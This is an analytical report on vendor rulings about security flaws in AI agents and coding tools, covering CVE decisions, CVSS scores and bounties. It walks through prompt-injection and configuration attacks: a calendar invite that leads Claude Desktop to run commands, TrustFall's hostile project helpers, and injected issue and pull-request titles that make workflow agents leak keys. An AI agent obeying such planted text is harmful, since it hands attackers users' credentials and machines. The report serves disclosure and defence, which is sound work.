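Anthropic's best evidence is the user's permission for Desktop Commander to run commands on their computer without asking. A user who grants it gives up the only step at which a person could have stopped the attack. That looks a lot like disabling a security feature, which is FIRST's first example of an unreasonable configuration. The CVE Program's rule on documented changes to default settings also supports Anthropic's position.

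The best evidence for LayerX's position is Anthropic's own marketing. In its launch announcement, *Desktop Extensions*, Anthropic promised to make these tools "accessible to everyone—not just developers". It said users could install them with one click from a curated directory, with "no searching GitHub or vetting code", and that its team would review submissions for quality and security. After LayerX's report, Anthropic described the same feature as a local development tool and advised users to be as careful with it as with any third-party software. A user who believed the announcement would have had little reason to think they still needed to vet extensions themselves.

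Anthropic's review also could not have caught this problem by examining extensions one at a time, because the danger comes from the combination. A calendar connector is harmless by itself, and a developer may sensibly let Claude run commands without asking while working on their own code. A user can make these two ordinary decisions months apart, so it is hard to say they *deliberately* put the computer in a vulnerable state, to use FIRST's wording. Geordie, which is otherwise sympathetic to Anthropic, says users need a better view of which combinations create risk.

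Installing both extensions easily passes the test. The standing permission is less clear, but it probably passes too if Claude Desktop offers it as a normal option and does not warn against combining it with outside content. Microsoft took a similar view of automatic approval when it accepted and scored the August 2026 flaw in Copilot Chat.

But that flaw also broke a limit on where the agent could write, and LayerX does not identify any comparable limit that Claude broke. LayerX writes that calendar data should never reach a command-running tool without "explicit, informed user consent at minimum once". Anthropic could answer that the user did consent once, when granting the permission. That consent was explicit, but it was hardly informed if the user was thinking about their own commands and didn't know that a stranger's calendar invitation could start one.

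### Why Anthropic fixed earlier extension flaws

Anthropic had accepted a similar report the year before. In July 2025, the security company Koi reported flaws in Anthropic's own extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. Koi's *PromptJacking* says an attacker could run code on a user's computer if Claude read a hostile web page while looking for the answer to an everyday question. Anthropic rated the flaws 8.9 and released full fixes on August 28. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* gives the same score and attributes the flaws to unsanitised command injection.

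Koi's attack also needed an installed extension, text from a stranger and a request from the user, and ended with code running outside a sandbox, so none of those features can explain why Anthropic rejected LayerX's report. The difference is that Koi had found a conventional programming error. The extensions didn't check the text they received, so a request to open a web page could run a command instead. Anthropic could fix that in its own code without changing what Claude was allowed to do.

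In LayerX's case, both extensions worked as intended, and Claude made a bad decision about how to use them together. Anthropic responded similarly to OX Security's report about MCP itself, calling the behaviour "expected" and declining to patch it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. Sorting bug reports by whether the software worked as intended is workable, but it leaves out attacks that do as much harm as the ones it covers. LayerX's attacker gained control of somebody else's computer, so nobody could dismiss the demonstration as a user attacking their own session.

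### Who should have prevented it

The outside analysts who spoke to CSO Online disagreed mainly about whether Anthropic had a practical alternative. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI vendor Oakie.ai, said that autonomous agents are meant to chain actions, so companies should control which extensions their staff install, but that Anthropic should still improve its permission boundaries. Steven Eric Fisher, a former head of cybersecurity at Walmart, partly blamed the lack of a common standard for agents' permissions, and said that any one vendor's fix would be improvised without such a standard.

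Rock Lambros, chief executive of the security firm RockCyber, called the attack the predictable result of connecting a harmless data source to a powerful tool "without a confirmation gate". Anthropic had already built sandboxing for Claude Code, its coding agent, so Lambros did not accept that the risk is unavoidable with agents. Frank Dickson of the research firm IDC also rejected that excuse and described a young company entering a field it did not yet understand. However, Dickson spoke of securing "the browser", though Claude Desktop is not a browser.

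Geordie considers three fixes and finds a serious drawback in each. Anthropic could stop Claude from chaining tools, which would remove much of the product's value. It could separate the tools' privileges, which would break legitimate work, or try to block prompt injection, which nobody can do reliably. Lambros's gate is narrower. Claude could usually work without asking permission, but would ask before running a command after reading something from outside. That would interrupt some legitimate tasks, and Claude Desktop would have to track where its instructions came from. Paz expected any repair to take weeks and force a full redesign.

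Paz also called for a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who secures each layer of an AI tool. Cloud computing already works this way, with the provider protecting the infrastructure and customers protecting their own settings. The proposal is more moderate than LayerX's report, which advises against using MCP connectors at all on systems where security matters. It also partly supports Anthropic's argument, since users would be responsible for some of the security.

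Anthropic places nearly all of the responsibility for security on users. Its spokesperson said in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar* that the security boundary "is defined by the user's configuration choices" and the computer's existing controls. That rule is reasonable for a developer who assembles the tools by hand, but it poorly suits someone who installed two extensions with a click each from a directory that Anthropic reviews.

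### After the refusal

The MNSA advisory listed the CVE number as "Not assigned", and no later record appears to have surfaced. A supervising organisation could still have overruled Anthropic. A CVE number would have been defensible because most people expect that a stranger cannot run code on their computer by sending a calendar invitation, and that expectation is a fair example of an implicit security policy. A record in February 2026 would also have come early enough for NIST's routine second scoring. Without a record, there was no official score to compare with LayerX's 10.

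Anthropic still offered desktop extensions in early December 2026. Its help page describes the tools in its directory as "Anthropic-reviewed" and says people can install them as easily as browser extensions. The company has added ways for organisations to limit them. In November it announced new security and administration features for enterprise customers (*Release notes*, 2026), and it says administrators can set a connector's actions to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". According to a changelog entry published after mid-June (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic removed the option to install extensions from local files, but the entry lists this change only under a heading marked "3P", and the December help page still explains how to install them that way.

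Anthropic does not present any of these changes as a fix for LayerX's attack. They mostly help companies with an administrator who knows which combinations to avoid. Organisations can also restrict staff to a list of approved extensions, but Anthropic leaves that list off by default, and employees can install anything in the directory until an owner turns it on.

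## TrustFall: does accepting a trust prompt amount to consent?

Anthropic refused to patch Claude Desktop against LayerX's calendar attack because, by its account, the user had allowed a tool to run commands without asking. A few months later, it declined a report about Claude Code in which the user had agreed to much less. That user had opened a downloaded project and pressed Enter at a prompt to trust it.

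Coding agents often show a trust prompt like this when someone starts them in a new folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on May 7, 2026, examines what a user permits by accepting it. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company, studied Claude Code in depth, and the company then checked three other command-line agents: Google's Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, accepting the prompt can also start programs that the project's files specify.

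### What the user's answer starts

These programs are MCP servers, which Claude Desktop's extensions also contain. A team that wants all its developers to use the same database connector might list it in the project, so that every member's agent starts it. Anthropic recommends sharing the list through the project.

The convention saves work among colleagues. But if a stranger wrote the project, accepting the prompt can run the stranger's program with all the user's privileges and no sandbox. The program can read login keys, cloud credentials and the source code of unrelated projects. Claude Code has a separate approval step for these helpers, but a project's settings can grant that approval in advance, so the user never sees the step.

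In TrustFall, the helper starts before the model does anything, so the attack doesn't involve prompt injection or depend on how the model responds. The remaining question is whether the user agreed to let the helper start.

The victim has to download the hostile project, start the agent in its folder and accept the prompt, none of which is unusual. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* notes that developers copy unfamiliar projects all the time, including tutorial code and libraries recommended on a forum. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis* describes Claude Code as finding and downloading the project on its own, which would require even less of the victim, but in Adversa's account the developer downloads it.

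### How the four dialogs differ

Adversa AI compared the four dialogs as they stood in May 2026:

| Agent | Mentions MCP helpers | Lists them by name | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code's trust dialog gave users more information before version 2.1. It warned that the project's list of helpers could execute code, and it let users trust everything, trust the folder with MCP turned off, or refuse. The newer dialog, labelled a "quick safety check", asks whether the user created the project or trusts it, and adds that Claude Code will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here".

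Adversa AI says this dialog "no longer mentions code execution", which is not quite right, since the word "execute" is still there. Its other criticisms are better. The word "here" suggests that the permission covers only the folder, but a helper can reach everything in the user's account. The dialog also describes what Claude Code will be able to do but omits what will start as soon as the user presses Enter. And it no longer lets users accept the agent's help with a project while refusing the project's helpers.

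Gemini CLI's list gives a careful reader names to check, but a name is weak evidence because an attacker can call a hostile program "linter", the ordinary term for a tool that checks code. Showing the full command would help only people who can interpret it, and even they might not see it. In a later finding that Adversa calls DeepJack, the command scrolled out of view in Cursor's dialog for installing helpers before the user approved it.

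### Anthropic's position and Adversa's reply

The main public source for Anthropic's reasoning is an appendix in which Adversa AI summarises the company's response. Anthropic did not respond to Help Net Security's request for comment.

According to that summary, Anthropic regards the trust dialog as the security boundary for everything a project configures, so a user who accepts it consents to the whole configuration, including the list of helpers and any settings that approve them in advance. Anthropic treats it as a vulnerability if code runs before the user accepts. It considers code that runs afterwards intended behaviour, so the report fell outside its threat model.

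There is a good case that accepting the prompt amounts to consent. The dialog asks whether the user trusts the project, which is arguably the right question. A hostile project can harm a developer in many ways once an agent is executing its files, so listing helpers in the dialog could draw attention away from that larger risk. TrustFall works only if the user says they trust a hostile project.

Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may put the boundary at the trust prompt, but argues that the consent is uninformed. It says a reasonable user takes trusting a folder to mean trusting the code inside it, not agreeing to let a program start unannounced and read files elsewhere on the computer. Developers normally decide whether to trust code when they choose to run it, and they can read it first. Some will open an unfamiliar project in a coding agent because they want help reading it, but they have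 to answer the trust prompt before they have begun reading.

The company also says the warnings are inconsistent. If a project's settings would let Claude act without asking permission, Claude Code shows a second warning in red, with "No, exit" preselected. It doesn't show this warning when the settings approve a helper, even though the helper can run before Claude uses a tool. Anthropic replied that the two settings affect different parts of the product, and that the red warning adds a layer of defence to one part and doesn't imply that the other lacks a boundary.

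That answers the criticism that Anthropic's threat model contradicts itself, but not the complaint about consent. If only the user's answer separates a vulnerability from intended behaviour, the distinction depends partly on how the dialog is worded. Anthropic made the wording vaguer and removed an option, yet it treats acceptance as covering the whole configuration. Its argument would be much stronger if Claude Code still showed the old dialog.

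Only Anthropic has ruled on TrustFall. Adversa AI compared the other agents after receiving Anthropic's response, then decided not to report to each vendor, reasoning that a convention cannot be disclosed privately. "Convention" is a fair description, because the problem extends beyond the four products. According to its documentation, Theia IDE, another code editor, holds back automatic helpers in an untrusted folder and starts them in the next session after the user grants trust. Because Adversa did not report to Google, Cursor or GitHub, its report contains no explanation from them of why they chose their wording.

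### Flaws that took effect before the user agreed

Anthropic's advisories match the position it described to Adversa. Four Claude Code flaws that received CVE numbers between October 2025 and March 2026 all took effect before the user accepted the trust dialog or without the dialog appearing.

The earliest is CVE-2025-59536, a bug that let code in a project run before the user accepted the trust dialog, according to the CVE Program's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025). The victim only had to start Claude Code in an untrusted folder. CVE-2025-65099 followed in November 2025 and affected people who had Yarn, a tool for managing software packages, installed. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Yarn's configuration files could trigger code before the user had accepted the risk.

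CVE-2026-21852 exposed data rather than running code. The CVE Program's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) describes a project that could redirect Claude Code's traffic to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent requests before showing the trust prompt, and these could reveal the user's API keys, which identify paying customers to Anthropic's service. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-33068* describes the last of the four, in which a project's settings could make Claude Code skip the trust prompt and put the user in a more permissive mode.

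CVSS 4.0 scores are available for three of these flaws, the last from OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026). In all three, the attacker is remote and needs no privileges, and Attack Complexity is Low.

| | CVE-2025-59536 | CVE-2026-21852 | CVE-2026-33068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it took effect | Before acceptance | Before the dialog appeared | The dialog never appeared |
| Attack Requirements | None | None | Present |
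| User Interaction | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| Impact on the user's system | High | Low | High |
| Score | 8.7 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Fixed in version | 1.0.111 | 2.0.65 | 2.1.53 |

GitHub's score of 5.3 for CVE-2026-21852 looks too low. Acting as the CVE Numbering Authority, GitHub rated the loss of confidentiality as Low, although FIRST gives a leaked administrator password as an example of High. With High confidentiality loss and no other impact, the score would be 7.1. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* contains no score from NIST, so GitHub's is the only official one.

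The two vectors differ only in Attack Requirements, so that metric accounts for the whole gap between 8.7 and 7.7. The description of the March flaw doesn't mention any special condition that the October flaw lacked, so the difference in scores is hard to justify.

Adversa AI lists three of these fixes (all but the Yarn one) and argues that Anthropic keeps repairing individual settings without reviewing the general practice of accepting risky settings from a downloaded project. Reviewing that practice is sound engineering advice, since a single review could prevent several future reports. But the list of fixes doesn't show that Anthropic ruled inconsistently, because a researcher could have predicted all five outcomes by asking whether the user had accepted the dialog yet.

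### Changes to Claude Code since the report

Anthropic's later changes mostly strengthen the protections that apply before a user accepts the trust prompt. Anthropic now documents that approvals committed to a project have no effect until the user trusts the folder. A release after the one Adversa tested extended this rule to a second settings file. Claude Code had previously applied that file's approvals even in folders the user had never trusted.

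In autumn 2026, Anthropic made a code review command check for trust before it runs other software. Anthropic also stopped Claude Code from registering plugin sources listed in an additional folder until the user accepts a trust dialog for that folder. An earlier change, described in Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026), made Claude Code ask before writing files that can run code, even when the user has chosen to accept edits automatically.

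Anthropic's current security page also lists a separate approval prompt for a project's helpers, which seems to be what Adversa wanted. But a project can include advance approvals for its helpers, and Claude Code ignores these only until the user trusts the folder. The documentation therefore implies that once the user accepts the trust prompt, the project's advance approvals can replace the user's own answer to the helper prompt.

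Adversa mainly recommends ignoring such approvals unless they come from outside the project. That would fit the existing design, because Anthropic already has a few settings that a project's files can't change. Teams that want shared helpers would have to approve them once on each computer, which is a small inconvenience.

### Tenable's report and Workspace Trust

Microsoft took a similar position when it declined Tenable's 2025 report about Copilot Chat, citing Workspace Trust, Visual Studio Code's equivalent dialog. The attack injected an instruction through the name of a file in a project. Tenable rated the flaw Medium and said in its advisory that no solution would be released.

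Tenable first contacted GitHub, which accepts reports only through a bug bounty platform that Tenable said it could not use. Tenable sent its report to Microsoft in August, after GitHub published Copilot Chat's source code with instructions to report flaws to Microsoft. Microsoft asked for a video, received one in September and declined the report on October 3.

In this attack, Copilot Chat still asked for approval before some actions after the victim had trusted the folder, whereas TrustFall gave the victim no later chance to stop it. Tenable also found that the injection failed on some attempts. It argues that users may approve actions quickly without understanding them, and that running a setup script looks normal in many projects. It adds that an attacker who plants fewer files needs the victim to approve more actions.

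The consent argument is therefore stronger here than for TrustFall, because the user sees a request to do something specific. Microsoft, however, relied on the weaker part of the argument, the user's trust in the folder. A user who trusts a folder has reason to expect its code to be safe to run, but little reason to expect that the assistant may take instructions from a file's name.

### What an accepted warning does to the score

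FIRST lists accepting a security warning before opening a file as an example of active user interaction in CVSS 4.0. Accepting a trust prompt is much like that, so an analyst scoring TrustFall would probably rate User Interaction as Active.

TrustFall and CVE-2025-59536 both end with a stranger's code running as the user, so the CVSS vector for CVE-2025-59536 is a reasonable starting point for scoring TrustFall. Changing User Interaction from Passive to Active, to account for the user accepting the trust prompt, lowers the score only from 8.7 to 8.6. For Anthropic, however, that acceptance determines whether there is a vulnerability at all.

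Both can be right, because an analyst scores a behavior only after someone has decided it is a flaw. Code that runs before the user accepts the trust prompt violates an explicit security policy. For code that runs after acceptance, Adversa would have to rely on an implicit policy, such as an expectation that trusting a folder doesn't immediately start unknown programs. Many developers probably expect that, but a CNA could reasonably disagree, since the user has just accepted the prompt.

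The score also doesn't depend on how informative the warning was. Gemini CLI's list of helpers and Copilot CLI's generic question would both count as active interaction and give a score of 8.6. An analyst might treat a vague dialog as no warning and choose Passive, but FIRST's examples don't set a standard for how clear a warning must be.

Scorers also disagree about what counts as active. Cybersecurity Help's *Insufficiently protected credentials in Claude Code* (2026) rates CVE-2026-21852 as Active, explaining only that the user must start Claude Code in the attacker's project. GitHub rated it Passive, which fits FIRST's wording better because starting a program in a folder is ordinary use and the victim had not yet seen a warning to override.

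### Do developers read trust prompts?

The argument about uninformed consent depends partly on how people respond to trust prompts, and the participants in this dispute offer little evidence about that. Adversa AI writes that developers click through generic prompts like this dozens of times a week, but gives no measurement. SecurityWeek compares the dialog to a browser security warning that "almost everyone almost always" allows, also without data. Tenable's remark about rapid approvals is a plausible guess about users.

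However, Claude Code normally saves the user's answer for each folder, according to Anthropic, so a developer who works on the same few projects will rarely see the dialog. Someone who opens many new projects will see it often and is also the most exposed to a hostile project.

Most folders people open are their own or a colleague's, and accepting the trust prompt is then correct, so a high acceptance rate wouldn't prove carelessness. A useful study would measure how often people accept the prompt for a project they have reason to doubt, and whether they do so less often when the dialog lists what will run. It could compare the old and new Claude Code dialogs.

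Anthropic evidently agrees that people tire of prompts. Its security page lists "prompt fatigue mitigation" among Claude Code's features, meaning that users can approve common safe commands in advance. New interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code now start in a mode where a second model reviews Claude's actions in place of the user. This mode reduces the number of approvals, but in TrustFall the hostile program starts before Claude has taken any action for the second model to review.

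Organisations can lock the relevant settings centrally so that they don't rely on each developer's attention. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security that the company has seldom seen customers do this securely. That is an impression from a firm that sells AI security, but it is based on observing real installations.

### Automated runs show no prompt

Software teams also run coding agents on servers, for example to review each proposed change to a project, where nobody is present to answer a trust prompt. An earlier version of Anthropic's security page stated that trust verification "is disabled when running non-interactively". Anthropic's current documentation likewise says that Claude Code loads a project's helpers without asking in these runs, because it can't show the prompt.

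An outsider who proposes a change to a public project could therefore include a hostile helper program, and the server would start it when the agent ran on that change. Adversa AI demonstrated this with the software Anthropic publishes for running Claude Code on GitHub. The helper could read any credentials the server held, possibly including the keys a company uses to release its software. Adversa used its own test project and planted a fake secret to make the leak visible, so the demonstration shows that the attack works but not how many real projects expose valuable credentials this way.

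Anthropic's argument about consent is much weaker here. Only the person who set up the automated run could have agreed, and they set it up before the stranger's change existed. They may have trusted the project as it was, but they hadn't judged the code submitted later.

Anthropic documents the behaviour and several ways to keep a project's helpers out, so it could still argue that the operator is responsible. Adversa agrees that operators can prevent the attack by running the agent only on changes that somebody has already reviewed. But Adversa also reports that Anthropic's GitHub software turns on a project's helpers automatically, so an operator who never changed a setting has consented to even less than the developer who pressed Enter. The CVE Program recommends treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities.

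Nobody takes part in the automated version of the attack, so User Interaction is None and the vector used above scores 9.3 (Critical) instead of 8.6. If an analyst counts the need for a server that processes outsiders' changes under Attack Requirements, the score is 9.2, which is still Critical.

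## Comment and Control: high ratings, small bounties and missing CVE records

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs, called workflows, when something happens in a software project, such as someone opening an issue or proposing a change to the code (a pull request). In TrustFall's automated variant, an outsider attacks a workflow by including a hostile program in a pull request. In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan showed that text alone, in a pull request's title or in an issue, could make AI agents from three vendors reveal the keys and access tokens that a project had given its workflow.

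Guan called the attack Comment and Control because both the instructions and the stolen data travel through GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the research, and all three vendors confirmed the findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the vendors had issued a CVE record or a public advisory when Guan published. No CVE record for any of the three findings seems to have appeared since.

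| | Claude Code Security Review | Gemini CLI Action | GitHub Copilot Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Anthropic | Google | GitHub |
| Where the hostile text was | The title of a pull request | An issue's title and comments | Part of an issue that GitHub's normal view hides |
| What started the agent | The workflow, automatically | The workflow, automatically | A person assigned the issue to Copilot |
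| What leaked | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | A Gemini API key | GitHub and Copilot tokens |
| Published score | 9.4 (Critical) | None | None |
| Bounty | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |

### How the vendors ruled

Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also expose GitHub tokens. After learning that it could, Anthropic raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100 in November. It told Guan that the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post. But Anthropic did block one command the demonstration had used and update the security advice in its documentation.

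Google accepted the report on Gemini and paid, but neither Guan's post nor the press coverage quotes Google's reasoning. Guan later told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective instructions to Gemini's system prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged. He said the attack on Anthropic's product still worked in principle, because Anthropic had removed one tool instead of limiting the agent to the tools a reviewer needs, but he had not tried a full bypass of the fix.

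GitHub first closed the Copilot report, calling the problem a known issue and saying it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep secrets away from the commands the agent runs. GitHub had also added a network firewall and a scanner for leaked secrets, and Guan's attack got past all three defenses. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026, but described the problem as a "previously identified architectural limitation".

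Guan published the 9.4 score without a vector string or CVSS version, and Anthropic issued no advisory that could supply them. In version 3.1, a vulnerability can score 9.4 only if it can be exploited remotely with low attack complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. Its scope must also be Unchanged, with two impacts rated High and the third Low. These ratings fit the attack Guan describes. But version 4.0 allows other combinations that score 9.4, including one where the attacker needs an ordinary account, so the score doesn't prove that Anthropic chose these ratings.

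Anthropic's bounties depend on more than severity, so a report can be scored Critical and still earn only $100. The bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 allow it to pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. They also treat flaws in its GitHub Actions products as "non-core" unless they affect its core systems. The rules may have been different when Anthropic paid Guan, but either clause would explain the amount.

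### Which projects were exposed

An outsider can attack a project this way only if they can trigger the workflow, the agent reads what they wrote, and the workflow has secrets to leak. GitHub's default settings block some combinations of these conditions.

Outsiders usually propose changes from a fork, their own copy of the project. GitHub (2021) says it runs workflows for pull requests from forks with a read-only token and no access to secrets. This made simple jobs such as labelling pull requests difficult, so GitHub added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`. According to GitHub's current documentation, workflows that use this trigger receive the project's own token and access to its secrets. GitHub advises projects to use it only when necessary and to make the default token read-only (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

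The fork rule is the best objection to the 9.4 rating. Claude Code Security Review reads pull requests, and under GitHub's default, a run started by an outsider's pull request has no secrets to steal. Guan acknowledges the default and answers that some projects give these runs access to secrets, but doesn't estimate how many. The agent needs an Anthropic API key to work, so a project that wants it to review outsiders' changes has to make at least that key available.

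An analyst using CVSS 3.1 could argue that such a project's configuration is unreasonable because it ignores GitHub's guidance. However, GitHub documents the trigger as a supported option for handling pull requests from forks. Its main warning is about running untrusted code, and its newer protection limits which code a workflow may download. An agent can read a hostile title without running any of the outsider's code.

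Issues have no equivalent of the fork rule. On most public projects, anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or comment on one, and a workflow triggered this way can have access to the project's secrets. The Gemini attack therefore needed less unusual settings than the attack Anthropic scored 9.4.

Microsoft recommends that agents in these workflows never combine untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that sorts incoming issues can easily have all three, since it reads strangers' text, holds an API key and posts replies.

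Attackers have already exploited this combination. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in February an injected issue title let attackers steal a publishing token from Cline, a coding agent whose developers used Claude to sort issues. They released an unauthorised version of Cline that installed a separate, harmless AI agent on users' machines. It was available for about eight hours. Microsoft has also seen injection attempts in public projects that use several vendors' agents. The Cline attack involved a different Anthropic product from the one Guan tested, but it shows that real projects meet the preconditions.

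### Nobody has to click

In most of the earlier cases, a vendor could point to something the victim did, such as asking Copilot a question, clicking a link or trusting a folder. With Claude Code Security Review and Gemini CLI Action, the attacker starts the agent by opening a pull request or an issue. No other person takes part, so User Interaction is None under either version of CVSS.

CVSS treats a maintainer's decision to set up the workflow as configuration, although a vendor might argue that it counts as user interaction. This case also avoids the ambiguity in EchoLeak, where the victim started the process that read the hostile email.

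Copilot is the exception, because someone has to assign the issue to it. For User Interaction, an analyst would choose Required in CVSS 3.1 and probably Passive in 4.0, since assigning an issue is ordinary use. Either choice lowers the score, even though the victim had little chance of noticing the attack. GitHub's normal view showed a harmless request and hid the instructions, even from someone who read the whole issue.

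### Three later cases

Researchers found more flaws in the same setting, and vendors handled them differently. The vendor or CNA scores below use CVSS 4.0.

| | Gemini CLI | Claude Code | Claude Code GitHub Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2026-12537 | CVE-2026-54316 | None apparent |
| What failed | Automated runs trusted every folder | Permission checks did not cover all of one website | Outsiders could get around a rule limiting who may start the agent |
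| Score from the vendor or CNA | 10.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| User Interaction | None | Passive | Not published |
| Other scores (CVSS 3.x) | 7.8 | 6.5 and 9.1 | None |

Google published an advisory for Gemini CLI on April 24, nine days after Guan's post, and credited other researchers. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) describes two problems. In automated runs, Gemini CLI loaded settings from any folder without asking whether to trust it, so a malicious settings file could run code. In a mode that skips approval, it also ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run, which exposed projects to text injected into issues. Pillar Security had sent its first report on April 16, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*.

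The CVE record followed two months later. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the hostile settings file, so anyone who reads only the record would not learn about the prompt injection. Google, acting as the CVE Numbering Authority, rated every impact High and judged that an attack would face no obstacles and require no special conditions, privileges or user involvement. These ratings give the maximum score of 10.0.

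INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) lists a second score of 7.8 under CVSS 3.x. Action1's *CVE-2026-12537* lists Attack Vector as Local, Attack Complexity as Low and Privileges Required as None. With those values, the 3.1 formula gives 7.8 only if User Interaction is Required. A Local attack vector is defensible because the attack arrives in a file, but requiring user interaction makes little sense for a flaw in runs with no user present. Changing User Interaction to None raises the score to 8.4.

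An attack nevertheless looked unlikely in mid-November, when OffSeq's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026) put the chance of observed exploitation within 30 days at 0.2%. Only 11% of CVE records had a lower estimate.

The second flaw was in Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, so the tool could contact pages controlled by an attacker without asking permission. An attacker who had already injected instructions could use this to make Claude leak data. GitHub, the CVE Numbering Authority for the flaw, scores it 6.0 in MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026). It set Attack Requirements to Present, which makes sense if it counted the separate injection as a condition.

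Intruder, a vulnerability monitoring service, lists a primary CVSS 3.1 score of 9.1, while GitLab lists 6.5. The higher score includes a High integrity impact, although the record describes only the disclosure of data. Without that impact the score would be 7.5, and if the attack also required user interaction, it would be GitLab's 6.5. One social media post collected on Intruder's page gives the flaw a score of 10, apparently because its author confused it with the Gemini flaw.

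**Claude Code GitHub Action** is a general-purpose product that lets Claude sort issues, review code and make changes in a project. By default, only people with write access to the project may start it. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that the access check also accepted any GitHub App, a kind of automated account that anyone can create. An outsider could therefore take over a project that used the product in one of its two modes. Anthropic's own project for the product was also at risk, and malicious code there could have spread to every project that used the product.

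RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Anthropic rated this flaw and several related ones 7.8 and paid $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus. According to The Hacker News, RyotaK demonstrated the attack only on test projects.

One of the related problems weakens the argument that maintainers are responsible for unsafe settings. Anthropic said in its documentation that letting people without write access start the agent was risky, but its own example workflow for sorting issues let anyone do so. Many projects copied the example, and their maintainers would have had good reason to consider the configuration normal.

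### Why some flaws got records

Severity does not explain which flaws have CVE records, since the flaw Anthropic rated 9.4 has none and a Claude Code flaw that GitHub scored 6.0 has one. It doesn't explain the bounties either, since RyotaK received 48 times as much as Guan for findings with a lower score.

Whether an attack broke a rule that the product was supposed to enforce explained most of the rulings on coding agents, and it is the better explanation here too. All three later cases involved such a rule, about trusted folders, permitted actions or who could start the agent. Anthropic said it had never designed Claude Code Security Review to withstand prompt injection, so in its view Guan had broken no such rule. A faulty check also has a clear fix, whereas Anthropic and Google only made Guan's attack harder to carry out.

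But GitHub had built three defences to prevent the leak Guan demonstrated, and it still issued no CVE record. RyotaK's permission flaw broke a documented rule and had a clear fix, yet it apparently has no record either.

A possible reason for the missing Copilot Agent CVE record is that GitHub runs the product as a service. Customers have no old version to replace, so the case for a record is weaker than it is for Gemini CLI and Claude Code, which people install and update.

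That distinction doesn't explain why RyotaK's flaw has no CVE record. Customers choose which version of Anthropic's GitHub Action to run, and RyotaK advised them to update to 1.0.94 or later. Google's record for Gemini CLI lists its GitHub Action as an affected product, with a fixed version, so Anthropic's action could have had a similar record. On April 29, 2026, Microsoft reported another way to leak secrets through Anthropic's action. Anthropic fixed that flaw in Claude Code on May 5, but Microsoft's account mentions no CVE number for it. Another flaw in Claude Code later received CVE-2026-54316. Anthropic's practice therefore looks inconsistent even among flaws it fixed in the same product.

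### What users lose without a record

Companies rarely follow every release of every program they use. They rely on scanners that compare installed versions with CVE records and other published advisories. The Next Web points out that when a flaw has neither, scanners can't match it and security teams can't track it, so people on older versions may never learn that they are exposed.

CVE-2026-54316 shows how a CVE record can alert other organisations to a flaw without their having to find it in Anthropic's release notes. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* reports that one of the company's developer products includes an affected version of Claude Code and that the company has deferred the fix. Its customers are still exposed, but they know about the flaw and can take precautions. The Linux distribution NixOS opened an entry in its own tracker (NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-1974*), and GitLab offers to detect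 the flaw in customers' projects.

A missing CVE record matters more when users have to change something themselves. Google warned in its Gemini advisory that updating was not enough, and told projects to review their workflows and decide which inputs to trust. The most useful protection against Comment and Control also depends on users, who have to give the agent fewer tools and secrets. Anthropic put its advice in the product's documentation, but a maintainer whose workflow already runs has little reason to reread it.

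A missing CVE record also makes the severity score harder to check. Both CVE records include a full vector and an SSVC assessment from CISA, but the 9.4 score has neither.

### The case for not issuing one

None of the three vendors has publicly explained in full why these findings have no CVE records, but their replies suggest several reasons. GitHub called the exposure a known consequence of how Copilot Agent runs and said it was looking for ways to restrict it. A design weakness may have no single faulty version and no end date. Guan believes a reworded attack would still work against Anthropic's product. If so, a record declaring one version fixed would give users false confidence. However, Anthropic could have listed every version as affected and recommended safer settings.

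Automatic updates are another reason. Wiz notes that most people who use Claude Code's standard updater received the fix for CVE-2026-54316 automatically, and Google's GitHub Action normally fetches the latest Gemini CLI. A record matters less if nearly everyone already has the fix. But companies that need stable software often pin a specific version, and they are also the most likely to depend on scanners.

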